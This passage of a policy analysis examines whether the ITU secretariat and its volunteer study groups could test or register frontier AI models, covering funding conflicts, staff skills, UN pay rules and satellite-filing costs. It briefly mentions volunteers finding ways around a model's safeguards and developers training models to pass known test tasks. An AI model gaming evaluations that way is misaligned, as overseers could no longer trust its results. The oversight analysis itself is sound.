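Supporters of an ITU role can reply that sponsorship need not affect oversight. Sponsors pay for a particular event, and the secretariat records what each payment is for. The Council could fund the testers from assessed contributions or compulsory fees on developers, and have them report to a manager with no role in fundraising. The AI for Good team could then keep seeking sponsors but would have no say over test results.

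The ITU already has some experience of this sort of arrangement. Amazon and Viasat, which both operate satellites, gave it money in 2025 while its Radiocommunication Bureau was processing governments' filings for satellite systems. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because testers of AI models have much more discretion than Bureau staff. The staff check filings against detailed published rules, so a government that suspected favouritism could point to the rule they had misapplied. Testers choose which attacks to try and when to stop, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell if a test had ended a day too early.

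Even with separate accounts, money given for one project would still help pay for the organization's general services, because the secretariat charges projects for administration. These charges brought in about CHF 1.46 million in 2025. The Secretary-General would also be responsible for both the summit and the test reports, and she would want the summit to succeed. The testers would be better protected if their head could publish findings without her approval.

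The ITU's existing rules on voluntary contributions deal mostly with purpose and disclosure. Article 33 of the ITU Convention allows the Secretary-General to accept contributions if the attached conditions are consistent with the ITU's purposes and programmes, and requires her to report them to the Council. Disclosure is fairly good in practice, since the 2025 list names donors of as little as CHF 1,000. The Council's papers on AI for Good mention no rule against accepting sponsorship from a company whose models the secretariat examines, though the secretariat has not needed one yet because it does not examine any models.

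If states made the ITU an examiner, the safest rule would be to refuse voluntary contributions from every company whose models it might have to examine. At 2025 levels, refusing money from the eight that contributed would have cost the ITU's AI work about CHF 1.4 million a year. Member states could replace that money by paying about CHF 3,900 more per contributory unit, a rise of 1.2%, but they have not raised the unit since 2006. Over half of the lost money would be Google's contribution to AI and robotics training. A ban on sponsorship of the summit alone would have cost CHF 612,500 and preserved funding for the school clubs, but Google would have remained the largest single donor to the ITU's AI work.

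## Secretariat staff and the skills they have

The ITU's regular budget for 2026–2027 provides for about 747 posts. Most of the people in these posts run conferences, handle finance and IT, process radio filings or manage development projects. They have long experience of bringing experts together and checking governments' paperwork. No team that tests frontier models appears in the ITU's main staffing and planning documents, and UN pay rules would make it hard to hire one.

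### Posts and their work

The ITU gave this breakdown of posts in its draft budget of April 2025:

| Part of the secretariat | 2024–2025 | 2026–2027 | Main work |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Conferences and Publications | 137 | 115 | Meetings, translation, documents |
| Information Services | 83 | 68 | The ITU's own computer systems |
| Financial Resources | 56 | 56 | Budget and accounts |
| Strategic Planning and Membership | 50 | 53 | Planning, relations with members |
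| Secretary-General's and deputy's office | 37 | 43 | Leadership, legal affairs, audit, buildings |
| Human Resources | 34 | 37 | Recruitment, pay, training |
| Administration and Finance | – | 2 | Management |
| **General Secretariat** | **397** | **374** | |
| **Radiocommunication Bureau** | **153** | **155** | Satellite and other radio filings |
| **Telecommunication Standardization Bureau** | **67** | **71** | Support for study groups, numbering |
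| **Telecommunication Development Bureau** | **144** | **147** | Projects, training, statistics |
| **Total** | **761** | **747** | |

Half of the posts are in the General Secretariat. Conferences and Publications has 115 of them, far more than the whole standardization bureau, because the ITU works in six languages and its members meet often.

The draft does not count engineers separately. Counting every post in the radio bureau, the standardization bureau and Information Services as an engineering post would give 294, or 39% of the total. The true number is probably much lower, since those units also employ administrators, editors and assistants. The draft allocates CHF 17.9 million over two years to the department that examines satellite filings, enough to pay roughly 45 people.

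These engineers mostly know about antennas, orbits and interference. Their mathematics and programming skills would help them learn to test a language model, but they have little time to do so. According to an ITU Council working group's *Report on the Outcomes of the 21st and 22nd Meetings* (2026), the radio bureau's director warned in January 2026 that his backlog would grow without more staff and modern software. He cited a recent filing for more than 200,000 satellites. Moving some of his engineers to AI would delay work that governments already complain about.

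Information Services is the department most likely to have staff who could run a secure computer system for testing. The draft cut 15 of its 83 posts, or 18%, the largest proportional cut to any department.

The secretariat has lost 77 of the 824 budgeted posts it had in 2006, or 9%. The ITU's own figures show a rise from 748 posts in 2018–2019 to 773 in 2020–2023 before another fall, although it described the decline as steady. Governments have therefore agreed to more posts within the past decade, even with the contributory unit frozen. The draft financial plan for 2028–2031, however, provides for fewer staff overall.

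The Council adopted a smaller budget than the draft, which could have changed the number of posts. But the secretariat's later list of savings does not include abolishing posts, so the adopted budget probably has 747 posts or very close to that.

Fewer people than that may be at work. Fifteen employees who left under a voluntary separation programme made up about 2.5% of regular staff, according to the ITU's *Progress Report on the Implementation of the Human Resources Transformation Plan* (2026), which implies around 600 regular employees. Vacancies probably explain much of the gap between this figure and the number of budgeted posts, although the ITU may also define regular staff more narrowly.

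The 747 posts also exclude jobs funded outside the regular budget, mostly by donors. Between the start of 2025 and February 2026, the ITU created 20 of these jobs and only 12 regular posts. It could hire a few AI specialists this way, but their jobs would last only as long as the donor's money.

### The average cost of a post

Staff costs make up about 81.5% of the CHF 333.24 million that the secretariat proposed for 2026 and 2027 together. This is about CHF 182,000 per year for each of the 747 posts. Salaries and allowances account for CHF 136,000 of this, and pensions, health insurance, education grants, moving costs and similar items account for the other CHF 46,000.

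This average is rough. The same budget lines also pay for short-term staff, who hold none of the 747 posts, and for retired employees' health insurance, so the true cost of a post could be lower. It could also be higher, because the secretariat reduced its estimate to allow for vacancies and turnover. If the money paid for only 600 people, the average would be more than CHF 225,000.

The average also varies within the secretariat. It is about CHF 191,000 in the radio sector, CHF 178,000 in standardization and CHF 163,000 in development, where some employees probably work in cheaper cities than Geneva.

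At the average cost of CHF 182,000 each, ten more employees would cost CHF 1.8 million a year, or 1.1% of the adopted budget for 2026. Ten model evaluators would probably cost more, because most of them would need senior grades, while the average includes clerks and assistants. The ITU could still fund these salaries if its members wanted it to, but persuading good evaluators to accept them would be harder.

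### Convening, judging and testing

People who say that an organization has "AI expertise" may mean very different things. For the oversight of frontier models, it helps to separate three kinds:

- **Convening experts** means choosing the right people, getting them to meet and helping them agree on a text. The organizers need to know the field well enough to notice who is missing.
- **Judging test results** means deciding whether somebody else's test supports the conclusions drawn from it.
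- **Running tests** means designing the tasks, operating the model and interpreting its behaviour at first hand.

Judging test results takes knowledge of how models are tested. Suppose an outside laboratory reports that Meridian, a hypothetical model, exploited three of 40 known software flaws. An official with no background in testing might conclude that the model is poor at hacking. A competent judge would ask how many attempts it had at each flaw. If it had only one, it might exploit 15 flaws if given 20 attempts at each, and a real attacker would keep trying. She would also ask which tools the model could use, whether the laboratory had switched off its safeguards, and whether the answers had been in its training data.

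She could do all this without being able to build the test herself, just as an editor can find the flaw in an experiment he could not have run. But she would need to have worked closely with people who run such tests, and to keep up with their methods, which change as models improve.

The ITU is good at running international meetings. It holds about 60 statutory meetings a year at its headquarters, and it planned to spend CHF 13.0 million in 2027 on its standardization study groups, according to the ITU's *Draft Operational Plan for the Union for 2027* (2026). Its staff know how to get rival governments through a difficult agenda in six languages. They know the telecommunications industry much better than they know the small group of people who test frontier models, but the ITU's AI summits and its work for the UN's scientific panel on AI have given it a way to meet those people.

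### Evidence of in-house evaluation skills

Sceptics often claim that the ITU has no in-house expertise in evaluating AI models. This could mean that nobody in the secretariat knows how to evaluate them, or that no post or unit is assigned to do it. Public documents are much better evidence for the second claim than for the first.

The operational plan for 2027 divides all the ITU's work into 43 outputs and gives the full cost of each. The largest is the processing of satellite and other space filings, at CHF 21.0 million. No output is named for AI or model evaluation, but the outputs are broad categories, such as "Partnerships and internal cooperation". The existing AI for Good programme is not named either, and a team of three evaluators could easily be included in one of these categories without being listed.

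The draft budget lists no AI department. Its smallest entry is a two-person office, but most entries cover dozens of people with different jobs, so a small AI team would not show up there either.

The Secretary-General's March 2026 report to the Council is stronger evidence, because it reviewed AI work across the whole organization. It described no team that could test frontier models, although she had good reason to publicize one and an evaluation unit with its own staff would have been among the most notable things in the report.

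The ITU has an Oversight Unit and an Evaluation Specialist, and slides from the ITU's *C26 Transformation Info Session* (2026) list oversight among the areas of recent achievement, but this is oversight of the ITU itself. The Council's 2026 agenda, published as the ITU's *Inaugural Plenary Meeting* (2026), lists the unit's two-year evaluation plan directly after its reports on internal audit and investigations. The specialist helped to train colleagues in evaluating projects, such as a scheme to connect rural schools. This work has almost nothing in common with testing whether an AI model can help to build a weapon.

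The secretariat does assess some AI tools for its own use. Its staff have been testing AI interpretation, and in January 2026 they told member states that the technology was not yet ready for technical meetings or governing bodies. This was a sensible judgement about whether a model works well enough for a particular job, and it was easier to make because the ITU employs interpreters who can immediately hear when the machine gets a sentence wrong. Testers assessing whether Meridian could help someone make a pathogen cannot check the model's instructions by following them.

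In 2025 the ITU trained "Copilot Champions", who encourage colleagues to use Microsoft's AI assistant, and taught support staff to use AI tools in running programmes. This training helps employees use AI better, but it does not prepare them to examine models.

The secretariat is also poorly placed to retrain its own staff as evaluators. It spent 0.3% of staff costs on training, against a target of 3%. Under the draft budget, that share would be about CHF 410,000 a year, or roughly CHF 550 per post. The ITU says it also uses free courses and teaching by its own staff. Still, only 21 employees received individual specialized or technical training in 2025. About a quarter of staff had not completed the compulsory cybersecurity course by February 2026, which would worry a developer asked to share an unreleased model.

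The secretariat could still have a few capable people. A programmer in Information Services might have a doctorate in machine learning, and someone who scores entries in the ITU's machine-learning competitions might know benchmarks well. Vacancy notices and organization charts can also list specialist posts that budgets and plans leave out. The secretariat itself may not know exactly what skills its staff have. In March 2026 it was still working on a competency framework and a skills matrix to record who can do what, and it planned to continue into the third quarter.

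The ITU very probably has no established team for testing frontier models, although it is unproven that nobody there could evaluate one. The secretariat appears better able to judge other people's results than to run its own tests, but its strength is in convening. It has technical staff who are used to checking outsiders' submissions, and possibly a few who understand AI benchmarks, but the available evidence does not identify anyone whose job is to judge frontier model tests. Two or three good appointments could change that quite quickly, but would not be enough to build a testing laboratory.

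### Hiring evaluators on UN terms

In its human resources plan for 2026–2027, the ITU (2026) named AI and data analytics as critical capabilities to recruit, in what it called a "highly competitive labour market". It probably meant people who could improve the ITU's own work, since the plan does not mention testing outside models. The ITU would have to use the same recruitment system to hire people who could test such models.

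The ITU pays its staff under the UN common system, in which UN agencies share salary scales and conditions of service. Support staff are in the General Service category, specialists usually hold professional grades from P-1 to P-5, and directors are D-1 or D-2. Managers describe a job's duties, and classifiers grade the job under standards set by the International Civil Service Commission, the UN body that deals with pay. Employees receive the salary for their grade, an adjustment for the cost of living in Geneva and any family allowances. The scarcity of a skill does not affect the grade, so a P-4 AI evaluator would be on the same scale as a P-4 accountant.

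If a developer offered an experienced evaluator CHF 400,000 a year plus shares, the salary alone would be nearly three times the average of CHF 136,000 that the ITU budgets for salaries and allowances. The real gap would be smaller, though still large, because senior staff earn more than this average and UN salaries are generally exempt from national income tax. The salary scale would prevent an ITU manager from raising an offer to close the gap. It would be an obstacle even if a government gave the ITU CHF 4 million to hire ten people at CHF 400,000 each.

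Some specialists would accept low pay to work for an international organization, live in Geneva or do something they consider important. National AI security institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, also have to compete with developers that can pay more. But a government can pay its own testers above the normal civil-service rate, while the ITU shares its pay scale with many other agencies. If the ITU made an exception for AI specialists, its radio engineers would probably ask for one too, and so might staff at other agencies.

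**Nationality.** When recruiting, the ITU must put the "highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity" first, while paying due regard to as wide a geographical spread as possible. Regular staff come from 114 countries, so a few appointments from the same place would hardly affect the balance. Nationality would matter more in a testing team. Many people with experience of frontier models live in the United States, Britain or China, and if seven of the ITU's ten testers were American, China could reasonably object to their examining Chinese models. The secretariat sends member states notices of external vacancies under the regular budget, which helps it reach candidates in more countries but gives governments an early chance to promote their own candidates.

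**Contracts.** A fixed-term post at the ITU attracts an average of 110 applicants, but that figure covers every kind of job, and an evaluator's post might attract few people who have tested a frontier model. For shorter work the ITU hires consultants under "special service agreements". It plans to replace these with a policy that lets managers approve contracts themselves and choose from lists of vetted experts, which should make it easier to hire someone at short notice. The policy also includes a single scale of fees, which could stop managers from paying extra for a rare specialist. Nine people were on loan to the ITU in February 2026, and borrowing evaluators could be quicker than recruiting them.

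The ITU uses the length of its hiring process as a performance indicator, but its plan gives neither a current average nor a target. Delays seem common enough to affect the draft budget, in which the secretariat lowered its estimate of staff costs because of "the time taken to fill current vacancies" and expected turnover. It also counted delayed recruitment for non-essential work among its savings. Because the budget partly depends on empty posts, a manager who wanted to hire quickly would be working against it.

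Many ITU employees stay for a long time. In December 2025 the ITU honoured 210 employees with more than 20 years' service, equal to 28% of all budgeted posts. Long service is valuable in a treaty organization, where an official may need to remember why governments accepted a particular rule many years earlier. It would be less useful in a testing team, which would regularly need new people with recent experience of the newest models.

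The location of the jobs might be easier to change. The secretariat is reviewing which posts need to be in Geneva, mainly to save money and strengthen its regional offices. It could use this review to place evaluators near the companies and institutes where their future colleagues work. But San Francisco would not suit a regional office meant to serve developing countries, and London would not save much money.

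Member states could remove some of these obstacles. The Plenipotentiary Conference can set basic salaries if necessary, so a special pay scale for evaluators is at least conceivable. But delegates would have to agree to pay a small group of new staff far more than their colleagues while the rest of the secretariat shrank.

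## Volunteer study groups as a source of expertise

Experts from outside the secretariat write the ITU's technical standards, several of which now cover how to assess AI models. The secretariat's lack of evaluators would matter much less if it could borrow these experts to examine frontier models, but they work for ITU members, which decide who takes part, on what subject and for how long.

### How members made an AI standard

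In December 2025 the ITU's members approved Recommendation F.748.77, a general framework for assessing foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Today's frontier models are all foundation models. The Recommendation sets out the steps of an assessment and the dimensions on which to judge a model, according to the ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025).

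Four Chinese organizations proposed the standard in June 2023: the telecom operator China Mobile, the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the research institute Zhejiang Lab and China's industry ministry. Their proposal, *Propose to initiate a new work item* (ITU, 2023), went to Study Group 16, which handled multimedia at the time. The group's meeting opened on 10 July, and the ITU posted the editor's first draft ten days later.

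The drafting took another two years. Members submit contributions, which may be a complete draft or a change to an existing text, and editors work the agreed changes in. *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation* (Klotz, 2023) explains that nearly every ITU standard is based on these contributions. A member that sends none therefore has little say in the wording. Seven people edited F.748.77. The ITU's work programme lists their names but not their employers. Most of them probably worked for China Mobile, the Institute of Computing Technology or Zhejiang Lab, which backed the text from start to finish.

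According to the ITU (2025), those three organizations and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, asked in September 2025 for the approval process to begin. Study Group 21, which had taken over the work, consented in October. Members then had a comment period, normally four weeks, before approval.

The secretariat supported this process and published the finished text on 11 March 2026, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*. Secretariat staff may well have advised the editors on format and procedure, but there is no public evidence that the staff wrote the technical content.

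A related standard, F.748.44, went through much faster. It deals with benchmarks, the sets of tasks on which testers compare models. China Telecom and the industry ministry proposed it in the ITU's *Proposed new work item on Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2024), and four people edited it. The ITU gives these dates for the two standards:

| Step | F.748.77 (general framework) | F.748.44 (benchmark) |
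|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 27 June 2023 | 1 April 2024 |
| Entry in the work programme | 22 August 2023 | 19 June 2024 |
| Study group's consent | 17 October 2025 | 24 January 2025 |
| Approval | 14 December 2025 | 16 March 2025 |
| **Proposal to approval** | **29½ months** | **11½ months** |

### Who pays for the experts

Members pay their experts' salaries and usually their travel, so a company that joins a study group pays for its engineers' time as well as its membership fees.

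This is why the ITU can produce so many standards on so little money. Its draft budget of April 2025 gives the standardization sector CHF 28.0 million for 2026 and 2027 together, before the sector's share of the Council's later cuts. Staff account for about 90% of the sector's costs, which leaves only about CHF 2.8 million over the two years for everything else, including the direct costs of study group meetings. The ITU planned to spend CHF 13.0 million on these groups in 2027 alone, but that figure also includes staff time and a share of central services.

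The ITU would need ten full-time employees, at about CHF 1.8 million a year, to replace 100 volunteer experts who each spent a tenth of their working year on a study group. The ITU's members supply this labour because they want standards that suit their products and networks. They might supply less of it if the task were to examine another company's model.

### Participation by country and employer

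Klotz counted 49,076 contributions to all the ITU's standardization study groups between 2000 and September 2022. They came from 153 governments and 654 other organizations, such as companies, universities and industry associations. These three countries sent the most:

| Country | Contributing organizations | Contributions | Share of total | Average per organization |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 78 | 16,952 | 35% | 217 |
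| South Korea | 15 | 5,963 | 12% | 398 |
| United States | 132 | 4,479 | 9% | 34 |

China's share of each year's contributions rose from about 4% in 2002 to 55% in 2021. Five companies (Huawei, ZTE, China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom) sent almost a quarter of all contributions over that period. The United States had more participating organizations than any other country, but they wrote far less.

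These figures measure activity better than influence, because a small correction counts as much as a draft standard. They also cover every subject, with a quarter of the contributions going to the group that deals with optical and home networks and only 12% to Study Group 16. However, the pattern is similar among the people who lead the drafting. SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China, counted 317 rapporteurs, the experts who lead work on particular topics, in the 2017–2020 study period. Chinese organizations supplied 29% of them and American ones 5%, or about 16 people. In 2001–2004 the United States had 60. China (2026) reported that it had 25 chairs and vice-chairs in ITU groups, in a brochure that also advertised its financial contributions.

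The types of employer are harder to establish for AI work. The ITU's *List of participants* (2025) for Study Group 21 is open only to people with an ITU members' account. The ITU's *Final list of participants* (2023) for the standardization sector's advisory group, which steers the study groups' work, is public. It lists 211 participants from outside the secretariat, of whom 134 represented member states, 65 Sector Members and seven academic institutions. Groups that draft standards probably have a larger share of company engineers.

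For foundation models, the proposals are better evidence. Only Chinese organizations signed the two described above and two others. State Grid, China's main electricity network company, co-sponsored one of the latter, on vision models. The central bank's Digital Currency Institute co-sponsored the other, on platforms for foundation models. China's industry ministry signed all four. Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* notes that this ministry also represents China in the ITU. The ministry can therefore propose a standard and also speak for China when other member states discuss it.

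### Frontier developers in the study groups

Baidu, which develops large language models, co-sponsored the ITU's *Proposed new work item on a "Framework for the foundation model platform"* in June 2023. None of the four proposals came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

Their absence from these documents does not prove that they stayed away from the meetings or sent no comments. Membership would not show whether they took part either, because a company can join the ITU for its interest in radio spectrum and never send anyone to an AI meeting, and a non-member can send an expert in its government's delegation.

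Cost is very unlikely to have kept the leading American AI developers out of the study groups. An Associate pays CHF 10,600 a year and may submit contributions to one study group, according to the ITU's *Membership categories*. The developers have probably decided that ITU standards matter little to their business, or that they can influence AI standards better elsewhere. In either case, the secretariat would be wrong to assume that its study groups already include people who have tested the strongest models, since most of those people work for the developers or for national AI security institutes.

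### The focus group on AI for health

The ITU's work on medical AI is evidence that it can evaluate AI. In July 2018, Study Group 16 set up a focus group with the World Health Organization (WHO) to develop a standard way of assessing AI that helps with diagnosis, triage and treatment. Focus groups do preparatory work for study groups, and anyone could join this one for free. More than 1,000 experts regularly took part over five years, according to the ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*. The group held 19 meetings, each attended by between 61 and 194 people.

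The group wanted to write guidelines and build a benchmarking platform that the ITU said would "allow independent quality assessment" of health AI. Companies did not want to share their data or products, so regulators could not inspect either. The group hoped to solve this problem, which would also face anyone testing Meridian. An ITU project document proposed that the software could serve as a "safe and neutral arbiter" between companies and regulators, and that each country's requirements be turned into automated tests to reduce the cost of getting a product approved in many places.

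The volunteers designed the platform as six software packages. One supplied common services such as storage and log-in. The others were to handle the following steps:

1. Collect medical data and store it securely, with a record of patients' consent.
2. Let specialists label the data, for example by marking a tumour on a scan.
3. Train models on data that stay in the hospital that holds them.
4. Test a model for bias, robustness and uncertainty, and ask its developer about ethics and governance.
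5. Report the results.

By June 2019 the group had reported its first trial benchmarking run, on AI that examines tissue samples, according to Fraunhofer HHI (2019), a German research institute whose staff held leading positions in the group. Nine of the group's 24 topic groups, including those on skin disease, malaria and snakes, later took part in trial audits. The assessment platform ran on the ITU's Amazon cloud account, so the ITU has hosted a system for testing AI models.

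Outsiders did most of the technical work on the platform. More than 40 developers, regulators and medical professionals from five continents helped build it, and their team leader came from MLlab.AI, a Swiss company. The ITU lists five of its own employees as the group's secretariat. Two grants from Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation, paid for the platform's development and helped people from poorer countries attend meetings.

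The trial audits were also much less adversarial than oversight. According to the ITU, their main aims were to train the topic groups in checking their own tools and to produce papers for a medical journal. Neither aim required an independent judgment on whether a product was safe to sell. The groups wanted their tools tested and helped with the audits, whereas the developer of Meridian might lose a great deal from a bad result.

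The ITU's Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health closed on 30 September 2023, having completed 36 of its planned documents and archived the rest. The ITU described the group's platform as a "proof-of-concept" and the work as "far from complete". According to the ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*, ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization have since continued the work as the Global Initiative on AI for Health, under which the platform's Open Code Initiative became the Open Code Infrastructure. The final report invites organizations to join the new initiative as donors, partners or academic members.

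The health project shows that the ITU can organize some evaluation of AI. With grants, a respected partner and five years, it assembled experts who built and tried out working software. The project is weak evidence that the secretariat could evaluate frontier models itself. Medical AI is also easier to score in one important respect. A pathologist can say whether a slide shows cancer and compare that answer with the model's, but there is no set of correct answers for everything a general-purpose model might help someone do.

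### Conformity and interoperability

The ITU generally leaves the testing of telecom equipment to outside laboratories. Its conformity and interoperability programme covers whether a product meets a Recommendation (conformity) and whether products from different makers work together (interoperability). Study Group 11's responsibilities include test specifications, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *ITU-T Study Group の構成*. After testing, manufacturers can declare that their products conform, and the secretariat keeps a database of these declarations. The secretariat also organizes events where companies try out their equipment together, and helps developing countries that want their own laboratories.

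The same division of labour could work for AI, with members writing the test specification and laboratories running the tests. However, a test of telecom equipment usually has a definite answer. If a phone has to send a signal within a certain time, two competent laboratories should agree on whether it does. Two equally competent laboratories could reach different conclusions about Meridian's safeguards because one thought of a better attack. Keeping a database of declarations would not prepare the secretariat to choose between those conclusions.

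### Speed and confidentiality

If the developer of Meridian gave the ITU a copy six weeks before release, a study group could do very little in that time. The two foundation-model standards moved forward at meetings in July 2023, April 2024, January 2025 and October 2025, about nine months apart. Experts can work online between meetings, and testing a model would not require the formal approval that a standard does. But the experts have other jobs, and their employers would have to free them for several weeks at short notice.

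The health group's experience also shows how quickly a field can overtake volunteers. Large language models became popular when the group was close to finishing, and it did not address them. Its members had spent years choosing topics, writing guidance and building software for an earlier kind of AI. A standing team of paid testers could have changed course sooner, since its manager could have given it different work.

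Confidentiality may be an even greater obstacle. Only people with an ITU member's account can read study group contributions. If a volunteer found a way around Meridian's safeguards and described it in an ordinary contribution, rival developers in the ITU could still read the instructions, as could officials from governments that the developer's own government regards as hostile.

The ITU could set up a closed group and require its experts to sign confidentiality agreements, but these would protect documents better than they would protect what the experts learned. An engineer who had spent a month studying Meridian would return to a company that might be building a competing model, and she could hardly forget what she knew. The health group recognized that companies dislike sharing their models, but a prototype run partly by volunteers from many employers would be unlikely to reassure a frontier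 developer.

### Impartiality and continuity

Volunteers often know a subject well because their employers have a commercial interest in it. In the health group, an employee of Philips, which sells medical equipment, chaired the working group on assessment methods. One of the three co-chairs on clinical evaluation worked for Ada Health, a company with a symptom-checking app. According to the ITU, employees of Bayer and AICURA medical helped write an introductory document on AI assessment, along with university and public researchers.

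This mixture is sensible for writing guidance. Companies know where products fail in practice, and regulators from Germany, China and India were vice-chairs of the group on regulation, so industry did not control that work alone. The same mixture would be much less acceptable for deciding whether a specific product such as Meridian was safe. An expert from a competitor might benefit if Meridian failed, and one from a company that used Meridian might benefit if it passed. The ITU could exclude both, but in a small field that might leave few experts.

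The experts' nationality would cause similar trouble. Chinese organizations proposed the ITU's methods for assessing foundation models, and an American developer could object to having people from the same organizations examine its model. There is no good evidence that these methods favour Chinese models, and other members could have contributed to the drafts or objected during the comment period. Even so, suspicion of bias alone could make a finding easy to dismiss.

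The record on continuity is more mixed. China Mobile, the Institute of Computing Technology and Zhejiang Lab stayed with F.748.77 for more than two years, which suggests that employers will support long projects when the result matters to them. Study groups also last much longer than any expert's involvement. But an employer can withdraw its people whenever its priorities change, and even a large country's participation can shrink, as the steep fall in the number of American rapporteurs shows. An overseer would have to test a modified Meridian a year later, preferably with someone who remembered how the first version had behaved. The ITU could ask a volunteer to return for this but could not require it.

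### Writing test methods

A defender of the study groups can accept all this and still argue that volunteers can write standards for testing models, even if they are the wrong people to examine a particular company's product. A standard can be public and need not mention Meridian, and experts with opposing interests can check one another's drafts.

The ITU's members have begun to approve standards for evaluating AI. According to its table of contents on the ITU's website, F.748.44 covers test datasets, methods and tools, and divides evaluation into automated and manual. In the same month, members also approved standards with evaluation methods for AI agents and for AI that writes code, both listed on the AI Standards Hub's *ITU-T F.748.38* page. The health project offers a way to improve such standards. The ITU saw "large potential" in standards developed and tested with actual software,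 and volunteers had already written a specification for labelling medical data alongside the platform.

The existing standards are only a start for oversight. F.748.44 sets requirements for a model's understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. These criteria would suit a company choosing a model for customer service, but they do not cover whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a bank's computer systems. Study groups could draft a standard on such dangers if enough members wanted one. It might require testers to report details such as how many attempts they allowed the model, so that outsiders could judge the result.

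Delay would matter less for a standard of this kind than for an examination of a single model. The need to report the number of attempts will probably outlast any particular set of tasks, so a method could remain useful even if members took a year to agree on it. The standard would have to leave out the tasks, because they would soon become too easy and developers who had seen them could train their models to pass. Someone would therefore have to write new tasks and keep them secret, and a study group is badly suited to this because its documents are open to every member.

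## What a registry of frontier models would require

The number of staff a registry needed would depend on what they did with the documents developers sent them. Two people could run a registry that only published the documents, but one that confirmed every entry and update on site could need more staff than the whole Radiocommunication Bureau.

### Three grades of registry

It helps to distinguish three grades by how much the staff check:

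- In a **deposit registry**, staff store and publish what developers declare.
- In a **checked registry**, they also make sure that each declaration is complete and that its parts agree with one another and with earlier entries.
- In a **verified registry**, they also compare the declarations with the world, using equipment, outside records or the model itself.

Meridian declared that it used 20,000 chips for 60 days of training. A deposit registry would publish those figures. Staff at a checked registry would check whether the figures matched the total computation given elsewhere on the form, and write to the company if they did not. At a verified registry, someone would also find out whether the company had really used 20,000 chips.

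The paper check can catch careless errors and clumsy lies, but a company that had used 40,000 chips could halve that number and every related figure, and the form would still be consistent.

### What an entry would contain

An entry would need roughly these fields:

| Field | What staff could check on paper | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, version and digital fingerprint | Whether another entry already has them | Whether the model on sale matches the fingerprint |
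| Legal entity and emergency contact | Company registers, and whether anyone answers | Who really controls the company |
| Earlier model on which this one builds | Whether that model has an entry | Whether the developer left one out |
| Place and dates of training | Whether the data centre appears in public records | Whether the training happened there |
| Type and number of chips, total computation | Whether the figures agree | Whether they are true |
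| Sources of training data | Whether the description is complete | What the data contained |
| Safety tests and their conditions | Whether the report has the required details | Whether another tester would get the same results |
| Safeguards and protection against theft | Whether the developer describes each one | Whether they work |
| Release date and form of access | The developer's website | Private or internal use |
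| Incidents and changes since the last entry | News reports and earlier entries | Incidents that nobody reported |

Some of the paper checks require technical knowledge. Engineers measure training computation in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs. If each chip in Meridian's declared run of 28.8 million chip-hours managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total would be about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A form that gave the total as 4 × 10²⁴ would be too low by a factor of ten, and an employee could spot this with a calculator. But she would have to know what rate is plausible for that type of chip, and the rate changes with each generation of hardware.

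Some fields could not be public. Details of how the developer protects Meridian from theft, for example, would help someone steal it. The ITU would have to keep such details in a separate, secure store, or leave them out and accept a less informative entry.

### What staff do with a satellite filing

The ITU's satellite filing service is a rough guide to the cost of checking complicated declarations. Its staff first decide whether a government's filing is fit to accept. They then examine it against technical and regulatory requirements, publish the results and help governments with their submissions, according to the ITU's *Proposed methodology for calculation of SNF cost recovery* (2025). ("SNF" stands for satellite network filings.)

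Software does part of this work. Since the start of 2026, governments have been able to use it to calculate the fee before they file. Engineers update the bureau's programs after every World Radiocommunication Conference and maintain older ones for procedures that have not changed. The bureau's director told the Council in 2026 that the programs run on outdated servers. He wanted to move the programs to the cloud, where they could process more filings at once. The ITU estimated that modernization would cost about CHF 3 million.

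The work takes the equivalent of 62.6 full-time employees, according to the ITU's *Satellite network filings* (2026). About three-quarters are in professional or higher grades, mostly P-4 and P-3, so this is not a clerical service. The staff cost CHF 11.79 million a year, or about CHF 188,000 each.

The time each filing takes is harder to estimate because the ITU's *Cost recovery for the processing of satellite network filings* (2026) gives the filings' value in francs but does not count them all. Invoices and free filings in 2025 were together worth CHF 9.9 million. That would be about 495 filings at CHF 20,000 each, the ITU's working figure for a coordination request (the type of filing with the longest delays), or about 285 at CHF 34,700, the average value of the filings that governments submitted free of charge. If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, each filing takes between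 200 and 350 hours.

This estimate is crude because fees do not closely follow the amount of work, and staff also spent time on filings they had not yet invoiced. It is still a better starting point than a guess, and it suggests that a serious examination on paper takes weeks.

### The cost of filings and the dispute over fees

The secretariat has put forward two very different figures for the full cost of this service. In 2025 it estimated CHF 22.8 million a year, and in March 2026 it proposed a new method that gave CHF 15.75 million:

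| Estimate | Direct costs (CHF million a year) | Indirect costs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| May 2025 | 11.00 | 11.81 | 22.81 |
| Annual report for 2025 | 12.57 | 10.67 | 23.23 |
| Proposed method, 2026 budget | 12.74 | 3.02 | 15.75 |

Direct costs are mainly the salaries of the people who process filings. Indirect costs are a share of general services, such as buildings, computers and personnel administration. Indirect costs were 107% of direct costs in the May 2025 estimate, which the ITU itself called excessive. They are 23.7% under the proposed method, according to slides in the ITU's *Satellite network filing (SNF) cost methodology* (2026). The figure fell because the proposed method charges filing work according to its share of office space (8.45%) and staff, not because the work became cheaper.

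Fees fall well short of costs on either estimate. The ITU earned CHF 16.2 million from filings in 2024 and 2025 combined. By its original method, the work cost CHF 46.0 million in those years, so fees covered 35% of it. By the method that gives the lower estimate, they would cover about half of two years' costs. Member states' contributions pay most of the difference.

The ITU budgeted for satellite filing fees of CHF 14 million a year in 2024–2025 but invoiced only CHF 9.7 million in 2024 and CHF 8.0 million in 2025. It attributed the shortfall to a change in what governments file. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, generally incur higher fees than constellations in other orbits, which now make up a larger share of filings. A fee schedule for AI models could go out of date in the same way, and probably faster.

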